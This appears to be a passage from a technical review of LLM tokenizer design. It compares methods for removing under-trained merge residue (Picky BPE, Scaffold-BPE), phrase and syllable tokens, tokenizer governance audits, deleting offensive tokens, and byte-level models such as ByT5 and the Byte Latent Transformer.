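The under-trained tokens that remained with F · log R · L were mostly merge residue, such as "OOLEAN" from "BOOLEAN" and "trieve" from "retrieve". Source counts can't identify these, because the full words occur in many repositories. Two methods from 2024 remove residue during BPE training.

Chizhov, Arnett and colleagues (2024), in *BPE Gets Picky*, check both parts after every merge. For a part x that has just merged with y, their method, Picky BPE, calculates

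IoS(x) = (number of times x and y occurred as a pair) / (number of times x occurred)

If the result reaches a threshold, usually 0.9, the program removes x from the vocabulary. In the small corpus, "xq" occurs eight times, always before "z", so its score is 1 and the program removes it. "The" occurs 16 times but only six times before "n", so the program keeps it with a score of 0.375. "Th" would also be removed because the corpus doesn't contain "this" or "that". In a real corpus, such words would keep its score below the threshold. The program can restore a removed token if the pair becomes frequent enough again.

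With a threshold of 0.9 and a vocabulary of 8,192, Picky BPE removed 160 tokens. These included fragments such as "roprietary" and "omenclature", and the tokens that replaced them included complete words such as "renovated" and "overcoat". Encoding the same text took 0.3 to 0.4 percent fewer tokens. The researchers trained small translation models for three language pairs, and these did about as well as models using ordinary BPE, or slightly better. Most of the removed tokens had short embeddings in the model trained with ordinary BPE, which is a sign of under-training, but the researchers did not prompt the model to confirm that the tokens were under-trained.

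*Scaffold-BPE* (Lian, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) uses a different test, subtracting each new token's count from the counts of its parts after a merge. If a part is then rarer than the next pair to be merged, it becomes a "scaffold" token, which can help to build longer tokens but never reaches the model. For instance, "zona" mostly occurs inside "Arizona", so the tokenizer uses it to build that word but splits any "zona" left on its own into "zon" and "a". LiteToken treats residue in finished models in much the same way, but Scaffold-BPE does this before training, so it can give the freed vocabulary slots to more frequent tokens.

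Scaffold tokens made up about 6 percent of a 32,000-token vocabulary. Lian and colleagues trained models of up to 6.7 billion parameters with and without them, on 100 billion tokens each. Without them, the largest model's average score on seven common-sense reasoning tests rose from 58.8 to 60.0 percent, and its score on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, rose from 15.6 to 18.9 percent. A smaller model also improved when both versions read the same amount of text, so the gain didn't come only from fitting more text into the same number of tokens.

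These are surprisingly large gains for replacing 6 percent of the vocabulary, especially since removing residue from finished models with LiteToken slightly lowered most scores. The new tokens might explain the difference, since in 32,000-token vocabularies they were on average 76 percent more frequent than the scaffold tokens they replaced.

Removing residue does not fix the problem of repetitive sources. When Chizhov and colleagues tried Picky BPE on code in 2026, 28,673 of its tokens occurred in new projects, compared with 29,240 for ordinary BPE. Picky BPE probably filled the freed places with more names from single projects. The 2026 paper suggests that the two approaches could work together, but Picky BPE and Scaffold-BPE both need their own tokenizing software. Picky BPE, for example, has to replay every merge and removal in the original order.

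*Counting and Min-Cost Encoding for Tokenization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a newer method that doesn't use merges. It first collects frequent strings of many lengths, then tokenizes the corpus with this oversized list and keeps the tokens used most often. For example, "significan" is a frequent string, but if "significant" and "significance" are both on the list, the tokenizer seldom uses "significan", so the method drops it.

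### Filling the last places with phrases

The last tokens that BPE creates are the rarest and the most likely to be under-trained. Rana and colleagues therefore run ordinary BPE, which merges only within words, only until the vocabulary has 180,000 tokens. For the last 20,000, they also allow merges across spaces, so a common phrase such as "in the morning" can become one token. They don't allow merges across the end of a sentence, because the resulting tokens could make the model's output unstable.

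To see whether this helps, the researchers trained two models of about a billion parameters. One used the new vocabulary, and the other used a vocabulary with the same first 180,000 tokens and ordinary BPE tokens after that. Following Land and Bartolo's method, the researchers averaged the embeddings of a few unused tokens and found up to 400 tokens closest to this average. Far fewer of these were among the last 20,000 tokens in the new vocabulary than in the other.

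The result is plausible, because phrases of common words are more frequent than the word fragments that BPE would otherwise add. But it doesn't show that the new vocabulary has fewer under-trained tokens overall. The list of closest tokens is fixed at 400, so if fewer come from the end of the vocabulary, more must come from the part that both vocabularies share. The researchers also didn't test whether the model could repeat the tokens.

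Merging across spaces could also put more spam in the vocabulary, because an English spam phrase could then become a single token, as Chinese spam phrases already can. Rana and colleagues allow these merges for only one tenth of the vocabulary, but the merges still make their tokenizer depend more heavily on a clean corpus.

### Building tokens from syllables

BPE can also cut a written character into bytes that mean nothing on their own. This is common in scripts such as Sinhala and Devanagari (the script of Hindi), where a single written syllable may consist of several Unicode characters with several bytes each. Darshana (2026), in *Separate Before You Compress*, prevents such cuts by fixing the syllables before any merging begins. For Sinhala, a syllable has to match the pattern

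C(HZ?C)∗(P|H)?M? or VM?

In the pattern, C is a consonant, H is the sign that silences a consonant's built-in vowel, Z is an invisible joiner, P is a vowel sign, V is an independent vowel and M is a final modifier. A question mark makes the preceding part optional, and a star allows any number of repetitions. BPE then merges whole syllables instead of bytes. Sinhala text needs 61.7 percent fewer tokens than with o200k, and Hindi text needs 27.0 percent fewer.

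Darshana reports that the new vocabulary has no glitch tokens and that all but 1,394 of its 128,001 tokens occurred in 1.5 million test sentences. These results show that the tokenizer produces no stray fragments of syllables and that nearly all its tokens occur in text similar to the test sentences. However, Darshana did not train a model, so it is unknown whether a model would mishandle some of the tokens.

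The design also has weaknesses that matter for safety. It replaces syllables that occur fewer than 100 times in the corpus with a single "unknown" token, so the model can't tell one rare syllable from another. This affected 0.08 percent of the test text, but names and deliberate misspellings are probably more affected than ordinary words. All text in other scripts still goes through o200k, which contains Chinese spam tokens. Sinhala and Devanagari text no longer reaches o200k, so o200k's own tokens for these scripts are never used. A developer who trained a model on the combined list of 328,020 tokens would have to remove these unused tokens or accept them as new under-trained tokens.

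### Auditing and the case for governance

None of these methods guarantees a clean vocabulary, so developers still need to check the finished list. Land and Bartolo recommend small test runs for this, which can require little hardware. In their experiments on code, Chizhov and colleagues needed only two graphics processors per model.

Alqahtani and colleagues want such audits to become standard and call tokenizer design "a governance decision, not incidental plumbing". They point out that a vocabulary serves some languages better than others. For example, GPT-2's tokenizer splits the Arabic word for "and they will know her" into 11 tokens, while Llama 3.1's splits it into three. Speakers of a badly covered language pay more for the same request, wait longer and fit less text into the context window for as long as the model is in use. A developer can often avoid this with a one-time effort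 at the beginning. They argue that if the choice affects millions of people who had no part in it, someone should make it deliberately and document the reasons.

In *MUTANT*, Rana and colleagues trained one tokenizer on all their languages together, and each script's share of the vocabulary roughly followed its share of the corpus. English made up 37.9 percent of the text and received 32.9 percent of the vocabulary. Whoever sets the proportions of the corpus therefore also roughly determines how much of the vocabulary each language gets.

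The checks that Alqahtani and colleagues propose cover the whole process:

- Before building or reusing a tokenizer, state the languages and purposes it has to serve.
- Count how often each token occurs, look for debris such as HTML fragments, and inspect the embeddings for under-trained tokens.
- Decide how much longer a text may become in one language than in another, and how to enforce that limit.
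- Test the tokenizer on typing errors, mixed languages and hostile input, including letters from different scripts that look alike.
- Record the cleaning steps and the known weaknesses, keep track of versions, and watch for problems after release.

Another proposal is to measure how much of the vocabulary a benchmark uses. If a test uses only 30 percent of the tokens, a good score provides little evidence about the other 70 percent. This also applies to safety tests, and developers could calculate the vocabulary coverage of a set of harmful requests in minutes.

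The argument is strongest where people's interests conflict. In a vocabulary of fixed size, more tokens for Arabic mean fewer for English or for code, and no measurement can determine which division is right. The argument is weaker for under-trained tokens, which hardly anyone wants and which are mainly a quality control problem. Alqahtani and colleagues don't say what difference between languages would be acceptable or who should decide if the developer and the users disagree. They describe their claims as hypotheses for others to test.

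### Removing offensive tokens

The methods described so far target waste and under-training, and none of them removes a token because of its meaning. Deleting offensive tokens as well would achieve less than it appears to, though it may seem an obvious step after the discovery of the spam in o200k.

Deleting a token, like blocking it, does not prevent the model from producing the same string in smaller pieces. If the training data contain the phrase, the model will still learn it as a sequence of several tokens. Deletion would mainly hide the evidence, since outsiders noticed the Chinese spam only because it was visible in the vocabulary.

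Deleting slurs from the vocabulary could even make moderation harder. A filter that works on individual tokens can easily detect a slur that has its own token, but no single token identifies a slur split into common fragments. *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints* (2023) tokenized a list of bad words and got 871 different tokens, some of which are bad only in combination with others. It is uncertain whether deletion would weaken a modern filter, because a filter can also search the decoded text or learn to recognize the sequence.

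Someone would also have to decide what counts as offensive in every language. For Chinese alone, Zhang and colleagues needed a panel of six researchers, and their automatic detector still flagged "sexual disease", a phrase that a medical assistant needs. A vocabulary for a hundred languages would require a hundred such panels, and their decisions would go out of date as slang changed.

Other researchers have dealt with offensive language at other stages. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a small German language model, filters the training documents. It removes a document only if the share of listed words is too high, so a single swear word doesn't exclude a whole text. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) blocked banned words while GPT-2 was generating text, by setting the probability of any token that would complete one to zero. This method leaves the vocabulary unchanged and lets a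 developer change the list at any time, but a model could still produce a banned word by splitting it into different tokens.

If a developer has removed a phrase from the training data, the model will probably handle it better when it is split into smaller tokens, as GPT-4 Turbo did with the older vocabulary. This is a good reason to delete many of the spam tokens in o200k, whether or not they are offensive. The same reasoning applies to a harmless username such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", so developers can decide which tokens to delete based on their frequency, without considering their meaning.

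### Models that read bytes

A more radical option is to have no learned vocabulary and let the model read bytes directly, as Google's ByT5 does. According to Alqahtani and colleagues, ByT5 handles noisy text better than comparable token-based models and did better on several benchmarks, especially at small sizes. But it is slower to train and much slower to run because its sequences are much longer. Rana and colleagues found that the gpt-oss tokenizer averages 4.55 bytes of English per token. A text of 1,000 tokens would therefore be about 4,550 bytes long, and the attention layers, which compare each position with the others, would have about 21 times as many pairs to process.

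Newer designs reduce this computation by grouping the bytes inside the model. Meta's Byte Latent Transformer uses a small model to estimate how hard the next byte is to predict, and starts a new group, or "patch", where the uncertainty is high. After "revolutio", for example, the "n" is easy to guess and can join the same patch. The large main model processes patches instead of single bytes. H-Net learns where to divide the text while it learns to predict it. Bolmo starts from a finished model with ordinary tokens and converts it to bytes, so even the decision to use a learned vocabulary need not be final.

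The main safety advantage is that a text has only one spelling in bytes, so an attacker can't split the same request in an unusual way, and no spam phrase or username can have an untrained embedding of its own. But the model still doesn't learn to read the 13 bytes that valid text never contains, though software can easily reject them, and it can still produce half a character. Developers still need to mark the turns of a conversation with extra entries that users can't type. Spam in the training data still affects what the model learns, but outsiders could no longer find it in a list of tokens.

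Alqahtani and colleagues argue that having a model read bytes moves the design problem without solving it. The model must learn to recognize words and other structure itself, and someone still has to choose how it groups the bytes. They see the longer sequences and extra computation as serious practical obstacles, and consider learned groupings difficult to train stably and to interpret. However, their evidence on the Byte Latent Transformer dates from 2024, and they say these models are changing too quickly for a definitive verdict.
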